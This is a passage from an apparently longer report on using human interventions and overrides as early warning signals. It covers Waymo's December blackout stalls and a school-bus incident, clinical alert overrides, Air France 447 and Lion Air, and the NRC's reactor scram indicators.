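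The accounts may also differ on when the trouble began. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, told the hearing that problems with the cars started "almost immediately", just as the city went dark. She may have meant nightfall, which would fit Waymo's timeline, or the start of the outage, in which case the cars were causing trouble hours before Waymo noticed a surge in requests.

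According to the city's telephone records, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo could have learned from these calls where its cars were blocking the road, even if it had misread its own data. But Waymo said the surge in remote assistance requests had also slowed the hotline, so this second source of information was delayed when the company most needed it.

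### How requests for help can block a street

Suppose a company has 40 remote assistants, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Together they can answer 80 requests a minute. If 90 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After 16 minutes, 160 requests are waiting, and since the assistants clear 80 a minute, a new request has to wait:

160 / 80 = 2 minutes

When demand is only an eighth above what the staff can handle, and every assistant is working as fast as before, a car that sends a request will stand still long enough to count as a stoppage event, even if it could have crossed safely without asking.

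Waiting time changes little below the limit. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others.

| Requests per minute | Average wait before an assistant is free |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 seconds |
| 70 | 2 seconds |
| 78 | 25 seconds |
| 90 | Grows for as long as demand stays this high |

Response times would barely change as demand rose from 60 to 70 requests a minute, even though the company had used up half of its spare capacity. The number of requests is therefore the better early warning here, provided managers know how many the staff can handle.

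Waiting cars can make the problem worse, because a car stopped in a junction holds up other traffic, including other robotaxis, which may then need help themselves. Smith noticed in pictures from the blackout that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others. Assistants may also take longer to assess junctions full of stationary cars. If the time per request in the example rose from 30 to 36 seconds, the assistants could clear only about 67 requests a minute, and the backlog would grow by 23 a minute instead of 10. Ten minutes later, a new request would wait almost six minutes.

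Delays also continue after the surge ends. If requests dropped from 90 to 70 a minute after the first 16 minutes, the assistants would need another 16 minutes to clear the backlog, assuming each request still took 30 seconds.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If each answered two requests a minute, as in the example, together they could answer 140 a minute. If 829 cars each asked for help every five minutes, they would make about 166 requests a minute. This comparison is rough because not all 829 cars were in the area at once, the assistants also served other cities, and Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has for each car in operation.

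Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported that Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, had called for rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe. In the example, with 90 requests arriving each minute, five more assistants would be just enough to stop the backlog from growing. But a blackout can multiply demand within an hour, and a company cannot train new staff that quickly. It would have to keep people on standby or borrow them from cities where demand is normal. An earthquake that affected several cities at once would make borrowing harder.

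The alternative is to reduce demand by taking cars off the road or having each car send fewer requests. If 20 of the 90 requests a minute were unnecessary, eliminating them would cut demand to 70 a minute and prevent a lasting backlog.

Unnecessary requests are more dangerous than a nervous safety driver's precautionary takeovers, because each request occupies an assistant whom another car may need. An unnecessary takeover adds noise to the record but does not use up anyone else's attention. Waymo said it introduced its confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The checks became a weakness when hundreds of cars needed confirmation on the same evening.

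### How much warning the requests gave

The surge in requests clearly showed that operating conditions had changed, but it is less clear whether it came before the harm. On Waymo's timeline, requests surged 46 minutes before the mayor reported the blocked fire engine, the earliest obstruction with a published time. The delayed ambulance has no published time, and Carroll's testimony does not rule out that cars were in the way much earlier.

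Even 46 minutes might not have been enough to clear the streets. Waymo's chief executive later told the mayor that her staff had cleared the reported locations before 7 pm, about an hour after the company suspended service. If Waymo had suspended service at 5 pm and clearing the streets had taken as long, some cars could still have been in the way at 5:46. With fewer cars stuck, clearing them might have gone faster, but the company would have had to act within minutes of the first sign.

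Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the hearing that the company did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. Waymo also found that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. A manager who expected power back soon could reasonably have preferred to wait.

The surge in requests also helped to cause the disruption, because the requests filled the queue that kept the cars standing. By the time their number was far above normal, they were already leading to some of the harm that the count should have warned of, which is why the lead time was so short. In the earlier example of motorway road works, by contrast, more takeovers reflect a danger that would exist whether or not anyone counted them.

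Waymo could have acted on earlier signs. Its cars had been encountering dark traffic lights since noon, and its own buildings had lost power by about 3 pm, two hours before the surge. Counting the dark lights that cars pass measures the change in conditions even if the cars don't request help. A rise from ten an hour to several hundred would have shown that requests for confirmation were likely to rise too.

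It makes more sense for Waymo to respond in stages than to suspend service whenever a few traffic lights fail. Suspending service that readily would strand passengers many times a year during outages that its cars can handle. As the number of failed traffic lights rises, the company could call in more assistants and stop sending empty cars into the area. It could then stop accepting new trips if assistance requests reached, for example, three-quarters of what the staff could answer.

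### What Waymo changed afterwards

By the time of its January filing, Waymo had set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It had also built a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests.

The value of an alert depends on where the company sets its threshold. Suppose the 40 assistants normally receive 40 requests a minute, and a spreading blackout raises that rate by 2 every minute.

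| Minutes after the rise begins | Requests per minute | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | An alert set at 60 sounds |
| 20 | 80 | The assistants reach their limit and a backlog starts |
| 33 | 106 | A new request has to wait two minutes |

The alert would sound 23 minutes before cars began to face two-minute waits. An alert based on stoppage events could sound only after those waits had begun. Waymo's alert is probably even faster, because it covers only requests about dark lights. A company could set its alert threshold with the same charts it uses for takeovers, but it should update them every few minutes instead of every day.

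The number of remote assistance requests means something different once Waymo has marked a region as having an outage. At the March hearing, Jain said that Waymo could now notify its whole fleet of a regionwide outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

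Suppose cars cross 1,000 dark traffic lights an hour during a blackout and request help at one in five, or 200 times an hour. After Waymo marks the region, they request help at only one in fifty. A blackout five times as large would then produce 100 requests an hour, half as many as the first. An alert set at 150 requests an hour would not go off during the larger blackout.

Requests can fall after Waymo marks a region as having an outage, even if the traffic lights are still out. The company should record when it marked the region, and divide requests by the number of dark lights the cars cross. The remaining requests may deserve more attention than earlier ones, because a car that still asks for help may have reached a junction where the rule for a four-way stop no longer applies, such as one where police are directing traffic by hand. Waymo wrote that police had to do this at some junctions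 during the blackout.

With fewer requests, assistants also see fewer of the cars' decisions, so no one may be watching if a car misjudges whose turn it is at a dark junction. Waymo could look for such mistakes by counting hard braking and near misses at dark lights in marked regions and comparing the counts with those from the same junctions on normal days. If these events were no more common at dark lights, most of the old confirmation checks were probably unnecessary.

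Later disruptions did not properly test either change because they had different causes. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes cars caught in holiday traffic. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo cars blocked flooded San Francisco streets on 18 November 2026 before the company paused its service at about 11 am. An alert for dark traffic lights would not have helped with the flooding.

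Waymo's response to the flooding showed that a company can act before its cars start sending assistance requests. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* notes that Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. Two cars still got stuck, one of them at a flooded junction. Five days later, the company announced a pause ahead of further storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). A storm forecast can give days of warning, while requests might give less than an hour. However, acting on forecasts means the company sometimes stops its service for a storm that its cars could have handled.

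Waymo could test its alerts without waiting for another power cut. It could add a few thousand artificial requests to the queue on a quiet night and see how soon the alert sounds, how long the waits become and whether managers act. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the blackout that regulators should demand some proof that the company could handle an earthquake. Such a drill could be part of that proof, although it would not show how the cars behave without a mobile network.

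### A prompt answer that was wrong

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped, as the law requires, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

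In a log of requests, this would look like a success, because the car requested help, received an answer and drove on. But the car was less safe after the answer than before it. If assistants gave wrong answers to 1 per cent of such questions in one month and 5 per cent in the next, illegal passes could become five times as common while the number of requests stayed the same.

The incident was one of a series. Waymo had recalled its cars' software in December after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses that school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). NTSB was also investigating the other Austin cases, but it does not say in its account how many involved remote assistance. A car that wrongly decides by itself that it may pass sends no request, so a count of requests misses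 that failure too.

NTSB had not determined the cause when it published this account. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated information. Neither explanation seems likely. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas staff. Waymo told the senator that signals take about 150 milliseconds to reach its American staff, and the bus stood still with its arms out the whole time. An unclear picture or a careless glance seems more plausible, but only the investigation can show whether either was to blame.

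A long queue could lead assistants to hurry and give more wrong answers. Suppose the 40 assistants in the earlier example cut their time per request from 30 seconds to 24. They can then answer 100 requests a minute, so no backlog forms when 90 arrive each minute. But if hurrying raises their error rate from 1 to 3 per cent, they give 2.7 wrong answers a minute instead of 0.8. A manager who rewarded short response times would see this as an improvement, just as Starsky's managers were pleased with their miles per disengagement.

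To measure the quality of the answers, a company has to check them against the recordings. If reviewers checked 1,000 random answers and found 10 wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. The company could also mix in questions whose answers it already knows, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. It should report errors separately for busy and quiet periods, and for different kinds of question, because a wrong answer about a school bus can do much more harm than one about a parked van.

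For the most dangerous questions, the company could require two assistants to agree before the car moves. If each made a mistake once in 100 answers, independently of the other, both would be wrong once in 10,000. In practice they would often look at the same unclear picture and make the same mistake, so the gain would be smaller. The second answer also takes another assistant's time, so the company would have to include it when calculating how many requests its staff can handle in a blackout.

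## Evidence from medicine, aviation and nuclear power

Hospitals, airlines and nuclear power stations also record when people overrule automated systems or take over from them. Staff at two hospitals can override more than four million alerts, while a reactor often runs for a year without an unplanned shutdown. A hospital can therefore measure its override rate precisely, but an airline or a power station may have only a handful of events and has to learn more from each one.

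### Why an override rate can hide a broken alert

Clinical alert software applies rules to a patient's electronic record. Each rule has a trigger, such as a doctor entering a prescription, and conditions, such as a second drug that interacts badly with the first. If the record meets the conditions, a message interrupts the doctor, who can change the order or override the alert. For an override, the software often prompts the doctor to pick a reason from a menu or type one in.

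A driver who takes over is usually correcting something the car did, but a doctor who overrides a software warning is going ahead with their own order. The override can hurt the patient only if the warning was correct. More overrides could therefore mean that a warning rule has got worse or that doctors have stopped reading the messages.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that many studies have found clinicians often override alerts. One reason is that the rule behind an alert uses only a few facts. It may detect that two drugs interact, but not that the doctor chose them deliberately and has already ordered blood tests to monitor for harm. After many irrelevant warnings, doctors may dismiss the next one without reading it, which researchers call alert fatigue.

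Clinicians also override alerts that they agree with. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers a single alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and clinicians overrode it 742 times (60 per cent). In 661 of those overrides, they selected a next step as the reason, such as measuring the blood pressure again, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient. Some probably took that step, and others may have picked an option just to close the window.

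Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives several examples. A reminder to check which medicines a new patient takes at home interrupted doctors who opened the task before the pharmacist had finished. An alert about patients at risk of suicide relied on old entries in the patient's problem list instead of the reason for admission. The override rate for a third alert depended on the number of patients and how ill they were, so it could change even if the rule did not.

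Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine faults involving the way a patient takes a drug. A common cause was rules that covered routes by which the drug does not reach the rest of the body. For example, an alert meant for steroid tablets might also appear for a steroid skin cream.

A hospital could easily miss such a fault if it watched only the override rate. Suppose an alert normally appears 1,000 times a month and doctors override it 900 times.

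| Case | Alerts a month | Overrides a month | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule works as intended | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| The rule also covers skin creams | 1,200 | 1,100 | 92% |
| The rule misses half of the patients it should cover | 500 | 450 | 90% |

The skin creams add 200 useless interruptions a month but raise the rate by less than two percentage points. The last fault is more dangerous, because doctors lose half of the 100 warnings they used to act on each month, and the rate does not change. Both faults show up in the number of alerts. If that number follows the Poisson model, its standard deviation is about 32 a month, so 1,200 and 500 are far outside ordinary variation.

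Statistical methods can search for such jumps automatically. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a study that tried six of them on four decision support systems, and all six found the known malfunctions. This is encouraging, but a test on known malfunctions cannot show how many unknown ones the methods would miss. A hospital with hundreds of rules would also need to know how often the methods raise false alarms. A rule that has been wrong since the hospital installed it would produce no jump for them to detect.

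Better detection of malfunctions would be valuable. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of harm from flawed decision support, quotes a 2016 study by Wright and others, which found that malfunctions are widespread and that existing checks are not good enough to catch them before they reach users.

### What clinicians' reasons add

A jump in the number of alerts shows when a rule changed, but engineers still have to work out what went wrong. If ten doctors override an alert and type that the drug is only a cream, the engineers know where to look. Comments like these can also reveal a rule that has been faulty from the start. When people give reasons for their overrides, those reasons can therefore reveal much more than the override rate.

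Hospital staff often override medication alerts without recording a useful reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 38 per cent of them and chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the decision, for another 43 per cent. They typed a comment in less than 0.5 per cent of cases, and 68 per cent of those comments were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". That leaves about one meaningful comment for every 1,000 overrides.

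At that rate, the 200 extra overrides a month in the skin cream example would take five months to produce a single readable comment. If doctors commented on one override in 20, the extra overrides would produce ten comments in the first month. Clinicians in the blood pressure study wrote 98 comments, or about one for every 13 alerts. Some disagreed with the recommendation, and others said the patient could not tolerate the drug.

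A hospital could probably get better explanations for overridden alerts by asking doctors for them less often. It could let doctors dismiss most alerts with one click and request a one-sentence explanation for a random one in 50. The override menu could also include an option for reporting that the alert is wrong for this patient, so that engineers could count those cases separately from overrides in which the doctor agreed with the warning but had a good reason to go ahead.

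Even excellent comments would not reveal an alert that fails to appear, because the doctor has nothing to override. Wright and colleagues' nine cases included faults of this kind. A hospital can find them by creating test patient records that should trigger each rule and checking regularly that they do.

The lesson about reasons applies best to other systems that interrupt people often, such as coding agents that request approval or driverless taxis that ask for confirmation. A remote assistant could take a second to press a button marking a question as unnecessary. Safety drivers are too busy to type during a takeover, but they could record a spoken explanation straight afterwards. Companies would have to check that people were not just repeating stock phrases, as happened in most of California's disengagement reports.

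### Autopilot disconnections before Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. At cruising altitude, ice crystals had blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. In a car, the autopilot disconnecting would be a disengagement started by the system.

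A simulation after the accident, which served the same purpose as counterfactual replay, showed what would have happened if the pilots had left the controls alone for about the first 50 seconds. The aircraft would gradually have rolled further to the left, but its height and nose angle would have changed little. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. It was close to a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift, 46 seconds after the disconnection, and it never recovered.

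Other crews had already faced the same failure. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France captains filed nine reports of unreliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and the similar A340s. Seven of the reports mentioned a stall warning.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2008 | An Air France crew reports the airline's first such event at high altitude |
| September 2008 | Another airline, Air Caraïbes, writes to the French regulator about two events, and the letter reaches the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) |
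| November 2008 | Air France sends its A330 and A340 pilots a note about six events |
| December 2008 | Airbus presents 17 cases from several airlines to EASA |
| March 2009 | EASA decides not to make new probes mandatory |
| April 2009 | Air France decides to replace the probes on its whole A330 and A340 fleet |
| 26 May 2009 | The first batch of new probes arrives |
| 1 June 2009 | Flight 447 crashes with the old probes |

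The rate rose before the accident. Airbus knew of 16 incidents in cruise between February 2005 and March 2009, of which four happened before 2008, nine in 2008 and three in early 2009. If the true rate had been steady until the end of 2008, the probability of nine or more of the first 13 incidents falling in that year would have been about 1 in 850. Neither Airbus nor EASA could explain the increase, and EASA asked Airbus for a yearly review to establish a trend.

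Part of the increase may have come from better reporting, since Air France only began sending its cases to Airbus in July 2008. The count was also incomplete. Its 16 incidents came from ten airlines, so at most seven could have been Air France's, but Air France had nine reports. After the accident, Air France searched its flight data and found six more events that no captain had described in a safety report. Its pilots had little to fear from reporting, because a 1974 agreement prevented the airline from using flight data to monitor individual crew members.

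The count did not lead to urgent action because every crew had coped. Airbus assumed that airlines trained pilots to handle the failure, so it classed it as "major", a category that did not require it to notify EASA. Air France interviewed most of the pilots who had filed reports and concluded in autumn 2008 that there was no immediate risk. But 17 safe outcomes are weak evidence that the risk was low, because if one such event in 20 ended in a crash, 17 in a row would still end safely about 42 per cent of the time.

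The pilots' responses were more informative than the frequency of the failure. In November 2003, the probes of an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM iced up. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the control would go, and then pushed it down hard when the stall warning sounded. At one point the nose was 13 degrees above the horizon. The aircraft's height changed by less than 600 feet, so the event would be counted as one more disconnection that ended safely. But its details showed that trained pilots could react to this failure with dangerous control movements, as the crew of flight 447 later did.

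A good description also helped the warning reach the regulator. FlightGlobal reported on a memo in which Air Caraïbes' flight safety officer showed that two of the airline's A330s had iced up in almost identical circumstances in August and September 2008. The airline decided to replace the probes on all its A330s and wrote to the French regulator. Nobody had told EASA about any new cases on long-range Airbuses since it took over the files in November 2005. Airbus had been closing cases internally because the aircraft's systems had worked as designed. Two well-described events at a small airline therefore brought the problem to EASA before the manufacturer's longer list did.

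More than eight months passed between that letter and the crash, which was long enough to replace the probes. However, new probes might not have prevented the accident. They did better in the manufacturer's icing tests, but no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions that crews met in flight.

Better training was another option, and the reports contained the details needed to design it. Air France's simulator exercise for unreliable airspeed took place shortly after take-off and set off no alarms, but the reports described events at cruising altitude, most of them with stall warnings. The total number of disconnections would not have revealed this mismatch.

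### The Lion Air flight the day before the crash

The second case involved a single aircraft and less than a day's warning. The Boeing 737 MAX had a new automatic function called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, neither the flight manual nor pilot training included information about MCAS.

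On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement was off by 21 degrees, and the installation test did not detect the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column shook throughout to warn of a stall, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew stopped MCAS with the cut-out switches, which turn off the electric motor that adjusts the tail.

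They then flew on to Jakarta, a decision the inquiry called "highly unusual", FlightGlobal reported. The captain entered three problems in the maintenance log but left out the shaking column. According to KNKT, the crew also did not report using the cut-out switches. Indonesian rules required the captain to log every mechanical irregularity and the next captain to check the entries before departure. KNKT found that the missing information made it harder for both the engineers in Jakarta and the next crew to take the right action, according to a summary by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

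The next crew took off the following morning with 189 people on board and met the same failures. KNKT lists 17 times that MCAS pushed the nose down in one period of just over four minutes. The pilots kept trimming it back up while working through a checklist for unreliable airspeed, and did not identify the problem with the tail. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing everyone on board.

A fleet-wide rate of pilots overruling automation could not have given this warning, because one extra event in a day would not stand out. A count limited to the cut-out switches would have been more useful. If crews almost never need those switches, a single use is enough reason to ground the aircraft until engineers understand why. But the most valuable information was that the switches had worked, and conveying that required a description of the event.

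A complete log might not have saved the flight. The aircraft had no working alert for disagreement between its two sensors, so the engineers might still have repaired the wrong part. The next crew might have forgotten the switches amid so many alarms, but they would at least have known how the previous crew had stopped the nose-down movements.

Boeing, like Airbus, had classified the failure as "major" because it expected pilots to respond correctly. It assumed they would readily notice the unwanted movements and, if these continued, follow the procedure for a runaway tail adjustment. When the first crew did so, the outcome matched Boeing's expectations. Engineers who assume people will intervene successfully may take each success as evidence that the design is safe, even if it was a narrow escape.

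Other systems can copy some parts of this reporting more easily than others. Airline pilots have professional training and a legal duty to report defects, and airlines employ people to read the reports. The owner of a semi-autonomous car has no such duty and may not know what to describe. However, a car can send its own data within minutes. A company could program its cars to report very serious types of intervention automatically and to keep the automated system off until an engineer has checked it. At Lion Air, the flight recorder had stored the activations, but the information did not reach the people who needed it before the next departure.

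### How the United States counts reactor shutdowns

A scram is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The plant's protection system can start one automatically, or an operator can do it by hand, which makes a manual scram an intervention. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains how the regulator calculates each reactor's rate over the previous four quarters:

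rate = unplanned scrams × 7,000 / hours critical

A reactor is critical when it sustains a chain reaction. The NRC uses 7,000 hours because that is one year of operation at 80 per cent of capacity. It counts both manual and automatic scrams, but not planned ones.

A rate of up to 3 puts the reactor in the green band, where the NRC carries out only its normal inspections. Above 3 the band is white, above 6 yellow and above 25 red, with closer oversight at each step. The NRC chose the first threshold so that about 95 per cent of plants would fall below it. It used computer models of accidents to set the other two at the rates where the estimated frequency of core damage would rise by 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year of operation.

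Just a few events can move a reactor from one band to another. Three scrams in 8,000 hours give a rate of 2.6, which is green, while three in 6,500 hours give 3.2, which is white. GlobalSpec reported that the Callaway plant in Missouri came under closer oversight after three scrams in 2020, when it also ran for fewer hours than normal. For a similar indicator, the NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) set a minimum of 2,400 hours, because below that a single shutdown could push a plant over the threshold.

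Scrams are so rare that the threshold is slow to reveal a rise in their rate. There were 92 in 2000, or roughly 0.9 for each of the country's hundred or so reactors. A reactor that runs for most of the year needs four to exceed the threshold. If scrams follow the Poisson model, a reactor with the average rate has just over a 1 per cent chance of four or more in a year, so about one reactor a year would exceed the threshold by chance. At twice the average rate, the chance is still only about 11 per cent, so the NRC would miss the doubling in nearly nine years out of ten.

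### Whether counting manual shutdowns makes operators wait

When the NRC introduced the indicator in 2000, some industry representatives objected to including manual scrams. They worried that an operator might hesitate to shut down a troubled reactor because the shutdown would count against the plant. Safety drivers with a target for interventions face the same pressure not to intervene.

Operators have an incentive to delay a manual scram only if the plant might recover without one. When an automatic scram is certain to follow within seconds, a manual one doesn't increase the count, because there will be one scram either way. But if there is a 30 per cent chance that the problem will clear up without a shutdown, waiting gives the operator that chance of avoiding a scram on the plant's record, at some risk to the reactor.

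The industry proposed instead counting "unplanned reactor shutdowns", defined as shutdowns in response to abnormal conditions, by any method, that took no more than 15 minutes. The new name sounded less like a penalty for using the scram button, but using the button would still add to the count. The time limit could also tempt operators to prolong a shutdown past 15 minutes so that it would not count.

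The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) describes a six-month trial in which participating plants reported the same eight scrams under both definitions. But when NRC staff reviewed all 92 scrams from 2000, they found 13 that companies would probably not have reported under the new definition. A simple clarification would have captured six of these, but nobody found a simple way to capture the other seven. The NRC kept the original indicator, concluding that the replacement did not resolve the concern about operators and would probably make unintended consequences more likely.

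The trial fairly tested which events each definition would capture, but it did not measure whether operators delay manual scrams, so this worry is plausible but unproven. The NRC could study it by looking at past events in which plant procedures called for a manual scram and comparing how quickly operators acted before and after the indicator began in April 2000.

According to *Performance Indicator Data Sheet*, a form from Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, the Canadian trip rate uses the same 7,000 hours but includes only automatic shutdowns. Canadian operators therefore have no reason to avoid a manual shutdown to protect this figure, and they can even improve it by shutting the reactor down before the automatic system does. The disadvantage is that the rate leaves out problems that operators catch early. A plant with one automatic and three manual shutdowns in 7,000 hours would score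 1 in Canada and 4 in the United States.

A regulator could avoid both problems by counting automatic and manual shutdowns separately and applying its threshold only to the automatic ones. It would still see a rise in manual shutdowns and could ask the plant about it, without penalising operators for being careful. A regulator of self-driving cars could do the same with disengagements by the system and takeovers by the driver, so that a driver's decision to take over would no longer affect the company's official rating.

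### Whether the reactor indicators predicted trouble

Before adopting its indicators, the NRC tested them on 17 reactors that its senior managers had already judged to be superior, average, declining or poor enough to go on a watch list. It reported that the indicators generally separated the superior plants from the poor ones but were less effective for those in the middle. Some of the poor plants had design faults or other problems that no valid indicator covered.

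This is only moderate evidence that the indicators give early warning. The NRC compared them with its managers' opinions because there were too few accidents to compare them with. The managers' earlier process had also used trends in performance indicators, so some of the agreement may be circular. The agreement also does not show that scrams came first, since a plant can have many scrams at the same time as managers rate it poorly.

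In the test, unplanned changes in power and failures of safety systems matched the managers' judgements more closely than the scram rate or any other indicator did. The NRC counts a power change when a plant alters its output by more than 20 per cent of full power, without a scram, within 72 hours of finding something abnormal. It regards both measures as leading indicators of more serious events, including scrams. Operators may reduce power to avoid a shutdown, so a plant in difficulty could have several power changes before its first scram. For a car fleet, the equivalent might be small corrections to the steering or speed that stop short of a takeover.

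The NRC also counts "scrams with complications", in which something else goes wrong during the shutdown, such as a loss of the normal water supply. In the agency's tests, this indicator captured every scram that the agency had treated as a significant event, whenever there was enough information to tell. But it counted those events rather than forecasting them, and *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) proposes abolishing it for this reason. Riti wrote the paper for the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry and would benefit from less reporting, but his argument is reasonable, since the NRC inspects every unplanned scram anyway. He also points out that the main indicator already counts all scrams, "manual and automatic", a feature that some in the industry opposed in 2000.

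The NRC expects a few serious events to occur "with little or no advanced indication of declining performance", so it sends inspectors to every plant regardless of its indicators. Fleets of cars have far more interventions than reactors have scrams, which makes a rise much easier to detect. But fleets change their software much more often than a power station changes its equipment, which leaves less time to detect a rise. Reactor operators also hold licences and train regularly for emergencies, so their interventions probably vary less from person to person than those of ordinary drivers.

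That training provides a kind of data that most fleets lack. In emergency drills, the NRC measures how often staff correctly classify the emergency, notify the authorities on time and recommend the right protection for the public. Plants now have to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time to stay in the green band. When the NRC set this standard, it estimated from inspection reports that staff had failed 51 of 1,410 such tasks, a success rate of 96 per cent. The true rate may have been lower, because the NRC assumed success wherever inspectors had not recorded a problem.

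These drills are a form of planted test event. The NRC saw that a plant could get a good score by coaching one team and using it for every drill, so it added a second indicator, which requires at least 80 per cent of the key emergency staff to take part. A car company that planted test events for its safety drivers would need a similar rule to prevent managers from testing only the best drivers.
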